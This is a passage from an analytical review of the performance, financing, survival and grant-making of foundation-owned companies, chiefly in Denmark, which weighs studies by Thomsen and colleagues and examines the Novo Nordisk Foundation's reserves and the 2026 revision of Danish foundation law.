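Schröder and Thomsen calculate their margins of error to allow for the fact that 20 years of accounts from one company are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Foundation-owned companies had an estimated return on assets 2.4 percentage points higher than the control group's, or 2.75 points higher after adding control variables. Their Tobin's q was higher by an estimated 0.51 without the controls and 0.54 with them. All four estimates are statistically significant, although the 2.4-point difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Relative to the control group's averages, these gaps amount to about a quarter more profit and 40 percent more market value for the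 same assets.

These results contradict the hypothesis that Schröder and Thomsen took from agency theory. The foundation-owned companies do not seem to have achieved them by inflating their reported profits. Schröder and Thomsen estimated how much of each company's reported profit came from unusual accounting adjustments, and found that these adjustments were slightly smaller in the foundation-owned companies.

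### How firm the advantage is

The equation has no separate baseline for each country, and the two groups have very different mixes of countries. Denmark, India, Austria, Sweden and Germany account for 1,000 of the 1,358 foundation-owned firm-years, while the United States and Japan account for 1,490 of the 3,108 firm-years in the control group. Denmark has 329 firm-years with foundation ownership and only 23 without, so the study compares Danish foundation-owned companies mostly with companies abroad.

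The common-law variable helps control for differences between Danish and American companies, but not between Danish and Japanese ones. Japanese companies make up about a third of the control group outside the common-law countries, and Japan's listed companies have long had low returns and valuations by international standards. Some of the apparent benefit of foundation ownership may therefore come from comparing foundation-owned companies with Japanese ones.

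Schröder and Thomsen find that foundation-owned companies spend much less on pay per employee, and suggest that people accept lower pay to work for a cause. But the mix of countries could explain much of this gap, because wages are low in India, and Indian companies account for 16 percent of the foundation-owned firm-years and less than 2 percent of the others.

An earlier set of slides by Schröder and Thomsen includes a stricter comparison of 318 listed companies, a third each foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned. With fixed effects for country, industry and year, the foundation-owned companies' advantage was 0.7 percentage points in return on assets and 0.24 in Tobin's q, neither statistically significant. When the fixed effects were replaced with the average performance of each country and industry, the advantages rose to 2.4 percentage points and 0.35, both significant. Schröder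 and Thomsen conclude that financial performance is "broadly similar".

The stricter comparison's margin of error runs from about 2.7 points below other companies to 4.0 points above them, so it is compatible with the 2025 result, with no difference, and with a noticeable disadvantage. A margin this wide is hard to avoid when a country has many companies of one kind and few of the other. In the 2025 paper, Schröder and Thomsen include country levels only in some supplementary tests. In countries with strong shareholder protection, the gap in Tobin's q remains in these tests, but the gap in return on assets is not significant once control variables are included. They also report that matching companies by country and industry gives consistent results, but they do not print the figures. It therefore seems safer to describe the performance of foundation-owned companies as similar to that of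 other companies than as better.

The size of the advantage also depends on which profit and which company one looks at.

| Estimate | Gap in return on assets (points) | Gap in Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, main result with controls | 2.8 | 0.54 |
| 2025 paper, median instead of average | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 2025 paper, profit after depreciation | 0.3 (weakly significant) | |
| 2025 paper, net profit | 0.4 (weakly significant) | |
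| Earlier slides, separate country and industry levels | 0.7 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Earlier slides, country and industry averages | 2.4 | 0.35 |

The main result uses profit before depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. After depreciation, the foundation-owned companies' advantage is only about a tenth as large. Higher depreciation in these companies could explain some of the drop, but the two groups have very similar amounts of fixed and intangible assets. Larger companies are also estimated to be more profitable before depreciation but less profitable after it. Schröder and Thomsen treat the two sets of results as consistent and do not explain the drop. Without an explanation, the figure of 2.4 to 2.8 points is weak evidence that foundation-owned companies are more profitable.

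The difference between the average and median gaps in Tobin's q suggests that a few very highly valued companies account for most of the gap. The median estimates do not control for industry, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the pattern fits Schröder and Thomsen's finding that the gap is about 0.4 outside the life sciences and about 1.4 within them. Novo Nordisk is probably one of the companies that raise the average. The sample ends in 2020, so it excludes the later boom in the company's obesity drugs.

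### Selection and survival

A failing company is worth little as a gift and cannot fund a foundation's grants, so the companies that foundations receive are likely to be better than average from the start. They may stay better for reasons unrelated to the foundation. Founders may also choose foundation ownership because of a company culture that researchers cannot measure.

Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample have held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. They add that unusually high profits typically fade within about five years, while a graph of their data shows no sustained decline. These points are reasonable but not conclusive. A strong brand or a good position in a growing industry can last for decades after a founder hands over the company, even if the founder did not foresee this. The graph compares the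 two groups' average profitability over the sample period, when most of the gifts were already decades old, so it would not show a decline in the first years after a gift.

Schröder and Thomsen's comparison by age is a better argument that the profitability advantage doesn't simply come from founders giving away companies at their peak, since it would then be greatest soon after the gift. Companies that had been under foundation control for more than 45 years had a return on assets, after depreciation, about 0.6 points above the control group, while more recent ones had no advantage. Tobin's q was about 0.5 higher than in the control group for both older and more recent foundation-owned companies.

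This also counts somewhat against drift, since companies that had spent longer under foundation control did not look worse. It seems at odds with Thomsen's 1999 finding that relative performance declined with the age of the company. But the two results need not conflict, because a company can be much older than its foundation, and the samples come from different countries and decades. Neither study followed the same companies from the time a foundation received them. The older foundations may have received better companies, or their worse companies may have disappeared.

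Schröder and Thomsen also tried to correct for selection statistically. One method uses differences in national foundation law to predict which companies will have a foundation as owner. It puts the advantage of foundation ownership at 12 to 19 percentage points of return on assets, which is hard to believe because it exceeds the average return for the whole sample. The method assumes that laws favorable to foundations affect profits only through ownership, but countries with such laws differ from others in many ways.

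Another test compared each company with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between companies, such as a strong brand, as the explanation. When a charitable foundation's share of the equity was 10 percentage points higher, return on assets was 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher. However, higher profits could also be what raises the foundation's share. Profitable companies often buy back their own shares, and if the foundation does not sell, its percentage rises.

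The most direct approach compares companies before and after they come under foundation ownership with similar companies that do not. Kuhn and Thomsen did this for Denmark in 2015 and, according to Thomsen, found no significant change in performance. This suggests that transferring a company to a foundation neither helps nor hurts its performance much, at least in the first years.

Survivorship bias is a related problem. Schröder and Thomsen took their ownership data from 2020 and then checked annual reports for changes, so a company that went bankrupt in 2008, or whose foundation sold it after years of losses, would probably not be in the sample. The average holding of 44 years is also calculated from survivors. Thomsen and Rose's sample has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they excluded companies that were not listed for all four years.

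Survivorship bias can make foundation-owned companies look either better or worse than they are. Weak investor-owned companies often disappear sooner, while a weak foundation-owned company may survive and lower its group's average. The comparison would understate how well foundation-owned companies do if more of the weak companies dropped out of the control group, but overstate it if foundations tended to give up control when things went badly. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need a list of all the companies that foundations controlled in, say, 1980, and what happened to each one.

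### Who paid for the research

Industrial foundations funded much of this research. On the title page of their 2025 paper, Schröder and Thomsen thank nine bodies for financial support, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Augustinus, COWI and William Demant foundations. Thomsen separately acknowledges a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Several of these foundations control listed companies of the kind the paper evaluates.

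An earlier project at Copenhagen Business School had similar backers. In *Corrigendum* (2019), a correction to their 2018 paper on foundations as long-term owners, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues added a missing acknowledgement of support from the business school and nine industrial foundations, including those of Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers full scientific freedom, and they state that nobody interfered. The same project produced the Danish study by Børsting and colleagues, which reported that the average foundation-owned company was less profitable than others, so foundation money evidently did not prevent the researchers from publishing unwelcome results.

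Not all the studies have such funding. Thomsen and Rose name no funder. Block and colleagues had a grant from the Jackstaedt Foundation in Wuppertal, which they say took no part in the research. They reported that firms owned by charitable foundations were less profitable.

Funding matters most where researchers choose between defensible methods, such as whether to include country levels or which profit measure to put in the main table. The 2025 paper includes many of the less favourable alternatives in its appendix, so readers can judge these choices. Still, most of the favourable results come from Thomsen and his co-authors in Copenhagen, and the less favourable averages come mainly from Franke, Draheim and Heiler in Konstanz. The two groups studied different countries with different control groups, so their disagreement does not prove bias on either side. An independent team could test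 the favourable results by repeating the international comparison with control companies from the same countries.

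## What the companies keep, pay out and invest

Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and the German-speaking countries borrow less than other companies and finance more of their assets with equity. But listed foundation-owned companies seem to pay out a larger share of their profit than other listed companies, so the evidence only half supports the common view that foundation-owned companies hoard their profits. Whether a large reserve is a sign that a company has drifted into serving itself depends mostly on what the retained money earns, which few researchers have measured.

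### Equity and debt

The main Danish evidence comes from Thomsen and colleagues, who compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other limited companies from 2003 to 2012. They left out financial firms, very small firms, and foundations whose business is secondary to their charitable or government-linked work. The average equity ratio was 0.52 in the foundation-owned firms and 0.42 in the others.

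The foundation-owned firms average 817 employees, compared with 38 for firms generally. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry and year, Thomsen and colleagues put the gap in the equity ratio at 11 percentage points against all other firms, 8 against other large firms and 6 against family firms. The comparison with family firms is probably the most informative, because families also tend to want their companies to last. The smaller gap there suggests that a good part of the 11 points comes from having a committed owner of any kind.

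In *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, Block and Fathollahi (2022) matched each of 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with another firm in the same industry with similar revenue. In accounts from 2010 to 2019, the foundation-owned firms had an average equity ratio of 47 percent, compared with 36 percent for the others.

The difference nearly disappears among large listed companies. In Schröder and Thomsen's international sample, borrowing averaged 21.5 percent of assets in foundation-owned companies and 22.8 percent in the control group. This measure leaves out unpaid bills and other liabilities, so it is not directly comparable with the equity ratios above.

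Foundation-owned companies may have had low debt before the foundations took ownership. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders probably choose foundation ownership when they think it suits the company, and that it suits companies with enough equity and cash flow to fund much of their own growth.

The equity ratio also holds up better after losses in foundation-owned companies than in family firms. A loss in the previous year went with an equity ratio 4.4 points lower in family firms but less than 1 point lower in foundation-owned ones, beyond the usual effect of low profitability. The difference between foundation-owned companies and other large firms was not statistically significant. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that foundations may be better than families at replacing lost equity. The accounts do not show how the ratio is kept up. A foundation may support its company by putting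 in new money, or the company may sell assets and repay loans, which could protect its balance sheet at its employees' expense.

### Dividends

A high equity ratio does not necessarily mean low dividends. Using the same control variables as in their study of profitability, Schröder and Thomsen estimated that listed foundation-owned companies paid out 8.7 percentage points more of their net profit than the control group, a statistically significant difference. If an ordinary company paid out 35 percent of its profit, a similar foundation-owned one would pay out about 44 percent.

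This result fits poorly with the agency view, in which managers without owners hold on to surplus cash. However, the estimate has the same weakness as the profitability estimates: it does not give each country its own baseline, and the control group contains many Japanese and American companies. It also counts only dividends, while American companies return a lot of money to shareholders through buybacks. The common-law variable should absorb part of that difference, but perhaps not all. Payout ratios are also erratic, because a company that keeps its dividend steady in a year of tiny profits can pay out several times what it earned. The result is good evidence against the claim that listed foundation-owned companies pay out less, and weaker evidence that they pay out more.

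It does not cover unlisted companies, which have no outside shareholders asking for a dividend. The claim about low payouts could still be true of them.

The foundation has a reason to want dividends, because it needs money for its grants. When the United States restricted foundations' business holdings in 1969, Congress worried that people who used a foundation to keep control of a business would care little about producing income for charity. The legal scholar Fleishman later replied, as Thomsen recounts in his 2018 review, that foundations have continuing expenses, so there is no clear reason to expect them to demand less than other owners. The international figures fit Fleishman's view better than Congress's.

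A company can have both a high equity ratio and a high payout if it grows slowly. To keep its equity ratio constant without issuing shares, a company has to retain enough profit for its equity to grow as fast as its assets:

share of profit retained = growth of assets / return on equity

A company that earns a 10 percent return on equity and grows 7 percent a year must retain 70 percent of its profit to keep its equity ratio steady, which leaves 30 percent to pay out. At 5 percent growth, it can pay out 50 percent and maintain the same ratio. One can therefore infer little about payout from a high equity ratio without also knowing the company's growth rate.

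### Slower growth

Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2012, while other firms grew by 6.7 percent, according to figures from Børsting and colleagues that Thomsen cites. Over twelve years, these rates would compound to 76 percent and 118 percent. The averages are not directly comparable, since most other Danish firms are much smaller and small firms often grow quickly from a low base. But Hansmann and Thomsen, whom Thomsen also cites, found that foundation-owned companies grew more slowly than several more comparable control groups and had steadier earnings.

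Block and Fathollahi found that sales grew by an average of 3.9 percent a year in the foundation-owned firms they studied and 7.2 percent in matched firms. The gap narrowed to 2.3 percentage points when they controlled for debt and other variables. In their estimates, a debt ratio 10 points higher was associated with about 1 point more growth a year, so the foundation-owned firms' lower borrowing could account for about a third of the original gap.

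They also compared slow-growing foundation-owned firms with other slow-growing firms, and fast-growing ones with other fast-growing firms, to see whether foundation-owned firms grow a little more slowly at all growth levels or mainly lack the most rapid growth.

| Position among firms, by sales growth | Gap for foundation-owned firms (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Slowest tenth | 1.1 higher (not significant) |
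| Slowest quarter | 0.5 higher (not significant) |
| Middle | 1.0 lower |
| Fastest quarter | 1.7 lower |
| Fastest tenth | 4.0 lower |

The foundation-owned firms do not seem to stagnate or shrink more than others, but they have fewer years of very rapid growth. Block and Fathollahi attribute this to caution, because rapid growth strains a firm's cash and management and can threaten its survival. Draheim and Heiler's results for Germany are similar, in that foundation-owned firms fall behind other firms only among the most profitable.

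Thomsen's more specific explanation is that foundations do not want to dilute their control by issuing shares and resist borrowing to pay for acquisitions. Block and Fathollahi had no data on acquisitions, so they could not tell whether the firms they studied bought fewer companies or sold less of their own products. Buying fewer companies would be a fairly harmless kind of slow growth, because acquirers often overpay. In his 2026 review, Thomsen calls limited access to equity the model's most important weakness.

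Block and Fathollahi report no effect on the number of employees. The average gap in growth was 2.0 points a year, almost as large as the gap in sales, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, and there was no gap for the median firm. If a typical foundation-owned firm does hire as fast as its competitors while its sales grow more slowly, its sales per employee are falling relative to theirs, which would be a sign of slack. The estimates are too rough to establish this, and the Danish finding that foundation-owned companies have high productivity is evidence against it.

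Foundation-owned companies do not always grow more slowly than others. In Schröder and Thomsen's sample of listed companies, sales grew by 7.6 percent a year under foundation ownership, about the same as the 7.1 percent in the control group. This result may differ from those in Denmark and Germany because listed companies can raise capital more easily, or because Indian companies in a fast-growing economy make up a sixth of the foundation-owned observations.

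### Cash and investment

Spare cash is a more direct sign of slack than equity, because equity may be tied up in useful factories. In Schröder and Thomsen's sample, listed foundation-owned companies held slightly less cash relative to their assets than other companies did. This correlation doesn't account for other variables, and Japanese companies, which are known for holding a lot of cash, may have raised the comparison group's average.

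More cash did go with a smaller advantage in profitability. According to their estimates, the foundation-owned companies' lead in return on assets was

5.3 − 0.23 × cash as a percentage of assets

in percentage points. The lead would be 5.3 points for companies with no cash, 3.0 points if cash made up 10 percent of assets, and nothing at about 23 percent. Schröder and Thomsen describe the gains as rising until cash reaches roughly 14 percent of assets and tapering off after that, but their equation is a straight line and has no such turning point. The pattern is what one would expect if boards without owners let cash sit idle or spent it badly. It is only weakly significant, though, and low profitability could itself be a reason for a cautious board to build up cash.

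The same listed companies invested more than others. Their yearly spending on buildings, machines and other fixed assets was higher by about 1 percentage point of total assets, compared with a sample average of 7.6 percent. With research and development included, the gap was about 1.3 points, which is weakly significant. Extra investment leads to extra depreciation, which may partly explain why these companies' lead in profitability almost disappears once depreciation is deducted.

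The Danish evidence on investment is less favourable. Thomsen and colleagues combined nine accounting measures into an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1. Foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and other firms 0.46. After adjustment for size and other factors, about two thirds of the difference came from the financing part of the index, which gives firms higher scores for holding cash and other short-term assets and for using long-dated debt. The employee part showed no significant difference. On investment, foundation-owned firms scored higher than firms in general but significantly lower than other large firms, which are the better comparison. The investment measures are crude, since one records only whether a firm reports any research costs. Still, the index is much stronger evidence that these firms are financially cautious than that they invest for the long term.

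Schröder and Thomsen also compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies. The unlisted ones added to their fixed assets faster, by about 3.2 percent of total assets a year, and their return on assets was 3.4 percentage points higher. Schröder and Thomsen conclude that freedom from outside shareholders helps a foundation invest patiently. The higher return counts against overinvestment as an explanation for the faster growth, because overinvestment should lower profitability. However, an earlier Nordic study by Hansmann and Thomsen, which Thomsen cites, found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were less profitable than similar listed companies.

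### When keeping the profit does harm

Retained profit compounds, so a company with a low payout looks impressive after a decade even if it uses the money poorly. A hypothetical company starts with equity of 100 and earns 10 percent on its equity each year. If it pays out 20 percent of its profit, its equity grows by 8 percent a year and reaches about 216 after ten years. If it pays out 50 percent, its equity grows by 5 percent a year and reaches about 163.

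The shareholders of the second company have also received more dividends, which they can invest elsewhere. If they earn 8 percent on that money, the shareholders of the low-payout company are still slightly better off, because their company earns 10 percent on what it keeps.

Now suppose the original business keeps earning 10 a year, but the company has run out of good projects and earns only 4 percent on profit it retains. The low payout then leaves shareholders worse off, even though it still produces the larger company.

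| After ten years | 20% payout | 50% payout |
|---|---|---|
| **New money earns 10%** | | |
| Company's equity | 216 | 163 |
| Dividends, reinvested at 8% | 40 | 88 |
| Shareholders' total | 256 | 251 |
| **New money earns 4%** | | |
| Company's equity | 193 | 155 |
| Dividends, reinvested at 8% | 33 | 78 |
| Shareholders' total | 225 | 233 |

(The figures are rounded, so a total can differ by one from the sum of its parts.)

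The table understates the harm because it shows the company's equity at book value. Investors who can earn 8 percent elsewhere would pay only about half the book value for assets that will earn 4 percent indefinitely. If the shareholder is a foundation, the loss falls on the people its grants would have reached.

The waste would be hard to spot in the accounts. After ten years, the low-payout company in the second case earns 7.1 percent on its equity and the other earns 7.9 percent. Both figures look respectable because they average the poor return on the new money with the higher return on the old business. Most of the profitability studies measure this kind of average, so a finding that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as others does not prove that they use their retained profits well.

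Dzansi's Swedish study comes closer to the right measure because it compared the growth in companies' market value with the new capital they had invested. Its result is fairly favourable, but it covers only 26 listed companies, where investors can punish a bad project through the share price. The risk of bad investment is greater in unlisted companies with strong old businesses and cautious boards, for which there is no comparable evidence.

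### Survival

Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of foundation-owned firms survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of other firms. They explain that this comparison is biased in favor of foundation ownership, because a founder typically gives away a company that is already well established, perhaps 30 years old, and companies that failed earlier could not become foundation-owned.

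To see how large this effect can be, imagine 100 companies founded in the same year, of which 60 close before they are 30. The founders of 10 of the remaining 40 then give their companies to foundations. Suppose the change of ownership makes no difference to survival, and half of each group closes in the next ten years. At age 40, 5 of the 10 foundation-owned companies (50 percent) are left, compared with 15 of the other 90 (17 percent). The foundation-owned group has three times the survival rate, the same ratio as in the Danish figures, even though foundation ownership had no effect.

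Thomsen and colleagues also looked only at firms that had reached age 30, to exclude early failures. By age 60, 80 percent of the firms with other owners had gone, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. Some bias probably remains, because a company that was 50 years old when its founder gave it away cannot have closed at 40, and founders are unlikely to give away a company that is about to fail.

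In a separate analysis of yearly closures, adjusted for size, profitability, industry and year, foundation-owned firms were significantly less likely to close than firms in general, and the difference was larger among big firms. The difference from family firms was smaller and not statistically significant. So the benefit may again come from having an owner who wants to keep the company, whether or not that owner is a foundation.

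Thomsen and colleagues also count firms that disappear in a merger or takeover as closed. A foundation that refuses to sell therefore makes its company more likely to count as a survivor, even if a buyer would have run the company better. Many founders asked for their companies to last, so long survival shows that foundations mostly carry out that instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of good management.

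### Managers who leave after losses

One of the more serious objections to control without owners is that nobody removes bad managers. In the Danish data, foundation-owned firms lost an average of 0.13 top managers a year, compared with 0.07 at other firms, but only because foundation-owned firms have more top managers. After adjusting for the number of managers and other differences, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned firms had 0.07 fewer departures a year than other firms generally and 0.03 fewer than family firms.

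Managers of foundation-owned firms are usually less likely to leave than managers elsewhere, but after a loss they are about as likely to. In firms generally, a loss in the previous year went with 0.03 more departures, while in foundation-owned firms it went with 0.11 more. After a loss, managers of foundation-owned firms are also more likely to leave than managers of family firms, perhaps because a family finds it hard to dismiss one of its own.

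This is some of the better evidence against the idea that foundation boards simply protect their managers, but it has limits. The data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations, so some of these managers may have left a struggling firm by choice. Among large firms, the stronger reaction to losses was not statistically significant. A loss is also an obvious sign of trouble. Theory gives more reason to worry about a company that makes a modest profit every year and could make a much larger one, and the study did not test how boards respond to that.

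### Whether employees take the surplus

If nobody can claim the profit, employees may get part of it as higher pay, easier work or greater security. Even small amounts can matter. If a company has assets of 100 and a wage bill of 40, paying 5 percent above the market rate lowers its return on assets by 2 percentage points, about as large as the differences in profitability that researchers argue over.

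The Danish evidence fits this idea. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour*, studied large Danish foundation-owned companies from 2001 to 2011. As Thomsen summarises their results, these companies paid higher wages, kept their employees longer and had a better reputation as employers. The higher wages may partly reward loyalty, since people who stay longer learn more about the company and become more useful to it. In that case the company also benefits from paying more, as the argument about believable promises predicts.

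In Germany, where Draheim and Franke found more staff but similar wages, the benefit seems to take the form of more jobs.

Schröder and Thomsen's international study found lower labour costs per employee at foundation-owned companies, which they acknowledge conflicts with Børsting and Thomsen's finding of higher wages in Denmark. They also found that foundation-owned companies scored higher on a rating of training and career development, which could be a reason for employees to accept lower pay. But the mix of countries may also explain the lower costs. The Danish study compares companies in the same labour market, so its finding deserves more weight, at least for Denmark.

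Higher staff wages would not by themselves show that the people in control had begun to serve their own interests. The pay of executives and directors would be better evidence, but it can't be seen in an average wage, because a modest premium for thousands of employees can add as much to the wage bill as a very large one for a few people at the top.

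## What the foundations give away and what they accumulate

A company can earn good profits for decades while the foundation that owns it does little for its charitable purpose. The largest Danish industrial foundations give away roughly 1 percent of their assets a year, so their wealth will usually grow faster than they spend it. Much of the low rate is explained by charters, many of which require the board to keep control of the company. Grants have also been rising, so the rate alone is not good evidence that the foundations have drifted toward serving themselves. But Danish law sets no minimum payout, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's reserves look larger than its stated reasons for holding them require. The United States Congress was concerned enough about the risk of neglect that in 1969 it barred most foundations from controlling companies.

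### How much they give

Thomsen puts the charitable grants of the largest Danish industrial foundations at about DKK 20 billion in 2024, or about 1 percent of their total assets. The official statistics in Danmarks Statistik's *Fondes aktiviteter 2024* (2025) give a similar figure for grants, with industrial foundations committing DKK 19.6 billion to charitable purposes that year, or 71.3 percent of the DKK 27.5 billion committed by all private foundations. These commitments often cover several years. Private foundations as a whole paid out DKK 24.2 billion in 2024, somewhat less than they committed.

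A foundation's grant rate is its yearly grants divided by its assets, so it depends heavily on how one values a controlling stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded DKK 10.9 billion in 2025 and paid out DKK 7.7 billion. Its annual report allows several ways of calculating the rate.

| Assets used in the calculation | DKK billion | Grants awarded in 2025 | Grants paid in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
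| Foundation's own balance sheet | 62 | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| Consolidated accounts of the whole group | 955 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Market value of Novo Holdings' assets, end of 2025 | 694 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| The same, end of 2024 | 1,060 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Investments other than the controlling shares | 238 | 4.6% | 3.2% |

The first row is useless as a measure of generosity, because the foundation's balance sheet records Novo Holdings at its historical cost, a tiny fraction of its value. The consolidated accounts are also a poor measure, because they include everything Novo Nordisk owns, although other shareholders hold most of its capital and lenders finance part of its assets. Market value is the most sensible basis, but it fluctuates widely. Novo Holdings managed DKK 1,060 billion at the end of 2024, according to Devex's *How Novo Nordisk's profits are reshaping global health funding*. A year later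 the figure was 34 percent lower, which BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* attributes to Novo Nordisk's share price.

Grants net of adjustments rose by about a third over the same year, from DKK 8.1 billion to DKK 10.8 billion. The foundation's grant rate doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 percent, but more than half of that increase came from the fall in the share price, so a single year's grant rate is a poor guide to what a board has decided.

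Lauritzen Fonden, a much smaller foundation, has a similar rate. Its *Grants 2024 (mio. DKK)* lists grants of DKK 69 million, or 0.7 percent of its DKK 9.5 billion in assets.

Grants have at least grown. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimated that the 100 largest industrial foundations gave about DKK 9 billion in 2010, an unusually high year. The 2024 figure is more than twice that, although the two estimates do not cover exactly the same foundations. The foundations' combined book equity also rose, from DKK 258 billion in 2007 to DKK 350 billion in 2011, or about 8 percent a year during the financial crisis. It would be a fairly clear sign of drift if grants had shrunk while reserves grew, but in Denmark both grew.

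### What a low grant rate does over time

Suppose a foundation earns 6 percent a year on its assets and gives away a fixed share of them at the end of each year. Its assets then grow at the difference between the two rates:

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + return − grant rate)

At a grant rate of 1 percent, assets grow by 5 percent a year and double in about 14 years. At a grant rate of 5 percent, they grow by 1 percent a year and double in about 70 years. The table shows two such foundations, each starting with 100.

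| After | 1% grant rate: assets | 1% grant rate: total given | 5% grant rate: assets | 5% grant rate: total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 339 | 48 | 128 | 141 |
| 50 years | 1,147 | 209 | 164 | 322 |
| 100 years | 13,150 | 2,610 | 270 | 852 |

The slow giver's yearly grants overtake the other foundation's in year 43, and its total grants catch up in year 65. This is a real argument for patience if a board expects to exist for centuries.

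Giving slowly disadvantages people who could have used the money sooner. If one discounts later grants at the same 6 percent that the assets earn, the slow giver has given away 38 percent of its original wealth after 50 years, and the other foundation 91 percent. The slow giver also catches up only if its board eventually decides that it has enough wealth. A board that always gives 1 percent keeps postponing most of the benefit, and the beneficiaries have no vote with which to stop it.

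If the 6 percent return includes 2 percent inflation, a foundation can give away about 4 percent a year and preserve its real wealth. One that gives 5 percent slowly loses purchasing power, while one that gives 1 percent adds about 3 percent a year to its real wealth. A duty to preserve capital could justify giving 4 percent instead of 5, but it can't by itself justify giving 1.

### Where the Novo Nordisk Foundation's wealth builds up

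The Novo Nordisk Foundation's own accounts show that it gives away everything it earns. Its profits for 2024 and 2025 total DKK 18.8 billion, and its net grants total DKK 18.9 billion. Profits accumulate in its subsidiary, Novo Holdings, which made a net profit of DKK 70.1 billion over the same two years and paid DKK 11.5 billion of it, or 16 percent, to the foundation in dividends.

The foundation's board acts as the general meeting of Novo Holdings, so the board itself chose the low dividend. But much of the 2024 profit came from rising valuations and a sale of Novo Nordisk shares, and valuations can fall. Life science investments returned DKK 23.9 billion in 2024 and lost DKK 0.4 billion in 2025. Novo Holdings paid out 35 percent of its profit in 2025, which is probably closer to normal.

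The usual defence of low grant rates is that foundations have to keep their controlling shares and so cannot give them away. Thomsen notes that many charters oblige the board to preserve and develop the company. Controlling shares make up DKK 456 billion of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's DKK 694 billion in assets. Excluding them raises the grant rate to 4.6 percent, close to what American law requires of foundations. But this rate overstates the foundation's generosity, because the excluded shares still produce income. Novo Nordisk and Novonesis paid Novo Holdings DKK 15.4 billion in dividends in 2025, more than the foundation's grants that year.

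The defence is stronger for Lauritzen Fonden, which has DKK 9.0 billion of its DKK 9.5 billion in subsidiaries. Its profit was DKK 600 million in 2024, but DKK 578 million of that was its share of a subsidiary's result, which the subsidiary may have kept rather than paid out. A foundation in this position can give much more only if it takes more money out of the company or sells part of it.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has DKK 238 billion outside its controlling shares. According to its annual report, the board must set aside enough for the foundation to take part in future capital increases at Novo Nordisk, Novonesis and other companies where it has a large stake. That is a sensible reason to hold a reserve, since a foundation that cannot buy new shares ends up with a smaller percentage of the company whenever it issues them.

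By a rough calculation, the reserve seems much larger than its stated purpose requires, even though the board would also want money for grants in lean years and might have to sell investments when prices were low. About DKK 124 billion of the investments are in life science companies and would be hard to sell quickly. The other DKK 114 billion is in securities, property and infrastructure, which the foundation calls a liquidity reserve. Subtracting the DKK 27 billion in grants that it has promised but not yet paid leaves DKK 87 billion. Novo Holdings owns 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk, so this would pay for its part of a share issue of 87 / 0.281 ≈ DKK 310 billion, which is more than Novo Nordisk's entire book equity of DKK 194 billion.

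There is little sign that insiders are consuming the surplus. In 2025 the foundation's administrative costs, including salaries and fees for board and committee members, were about DKK 590 million, or 7.7 percent of the grants it paid. This excludes Novo Holdings' own costs. If the foundation has drifted, it has drifted towards size and security, and its charter partly justifies the emphasis on security.

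### What the grants are for

A board can also neglect a purpose by giving the money to something else. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter names medical research and diabetes hospital research before "other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes". This last category received 67 percent of the grants between 2021 and 2025, and 73 percent in 2025 alone. The rest went to medical research. The foundation's breakdown has no separate line for diabetes hospitals, although some of the medical grants may well reach them. None of this breaches the charter, because the last purpose is broad enough to cover almost any worthy cause.

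The foundation's largest single commitment was to the Green Tripartite, an agreement to turn Danish farmland into forest and nature. In 2024 it promised DKK 10 billion over ten years, on top of the DKK 30 billion the state had set aside. *Gavernes magt*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Politiken by the political scientist Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz and three colleagues, quotes a text message from a foundation director telling a senior civil servant that the amount had been approved. The piece says the parties settled the gift within a few weeks and without public debate, and argues that foundations' grants depend heavily on personal networks.

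The figures give their argument some support. The foundation awarded 28 percent of its 2025 grants, or DKK 3.1 billion, in open competition, and 16 percent of applicants succeeded. Across all Danish private foundations, Danmarks Statistik found that researchers had to compete for half of the research money in 2024. A board can choose good projects without a competition, and large public schemes are hard to award through one. But choosing freely among worthy causes gives a board influence, one of the few personal rewards that the nondistribution constraint does not restrict.

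### Danish rules on grants and reserves

Danish law obliges a foundation's board to make grants for the purposes in the charter and lets it keep "reasonable" reserves. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), the revision bill that the government put to the Danish parliament in June, keeps that balance. It adds an explicit duty to realise the charter's purposes, including through grants, and repeats that the board may make reasonable allocations to consolidate the foundation. Neither clause sets a percentage, so a board that gives 1 percent of its assets and one that gives 5 percent can both comply. The supervisory authority could in principle object to an unreasonable reserve, but it has no fixed standard to apply.

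The revision makes giving easier. Previously, a board had to reserve money for the coming year's grants in a "distribution frame". The consultancy PwC explains that the bill abolishes the frame and lets a foundation also give away profit from the current year. A board can therefore no longer cite the frame as a reason for holding money back. PwC adds that a foundation may pursue its purpose in ways other than grants. This helps a foundation that wants to invest in a research facility, for example, but it also makes low grants easier to defend.

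Eisenberg (2026) reported in *Fonde får friere tøjler* in September that parliament had passed the new rules and that they would take effect that month. The minister responsible, Lidegaard (2026), said in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* that the main aim was to reduce burdens on foundations. One burden was the need for the second agency's consent to a change of purpose. The bill removes that requirement and leaves the decision to the supervisory authority alone. As before, the authority may allow a change only if the old purpose has become unsuitable or very hard to follow.

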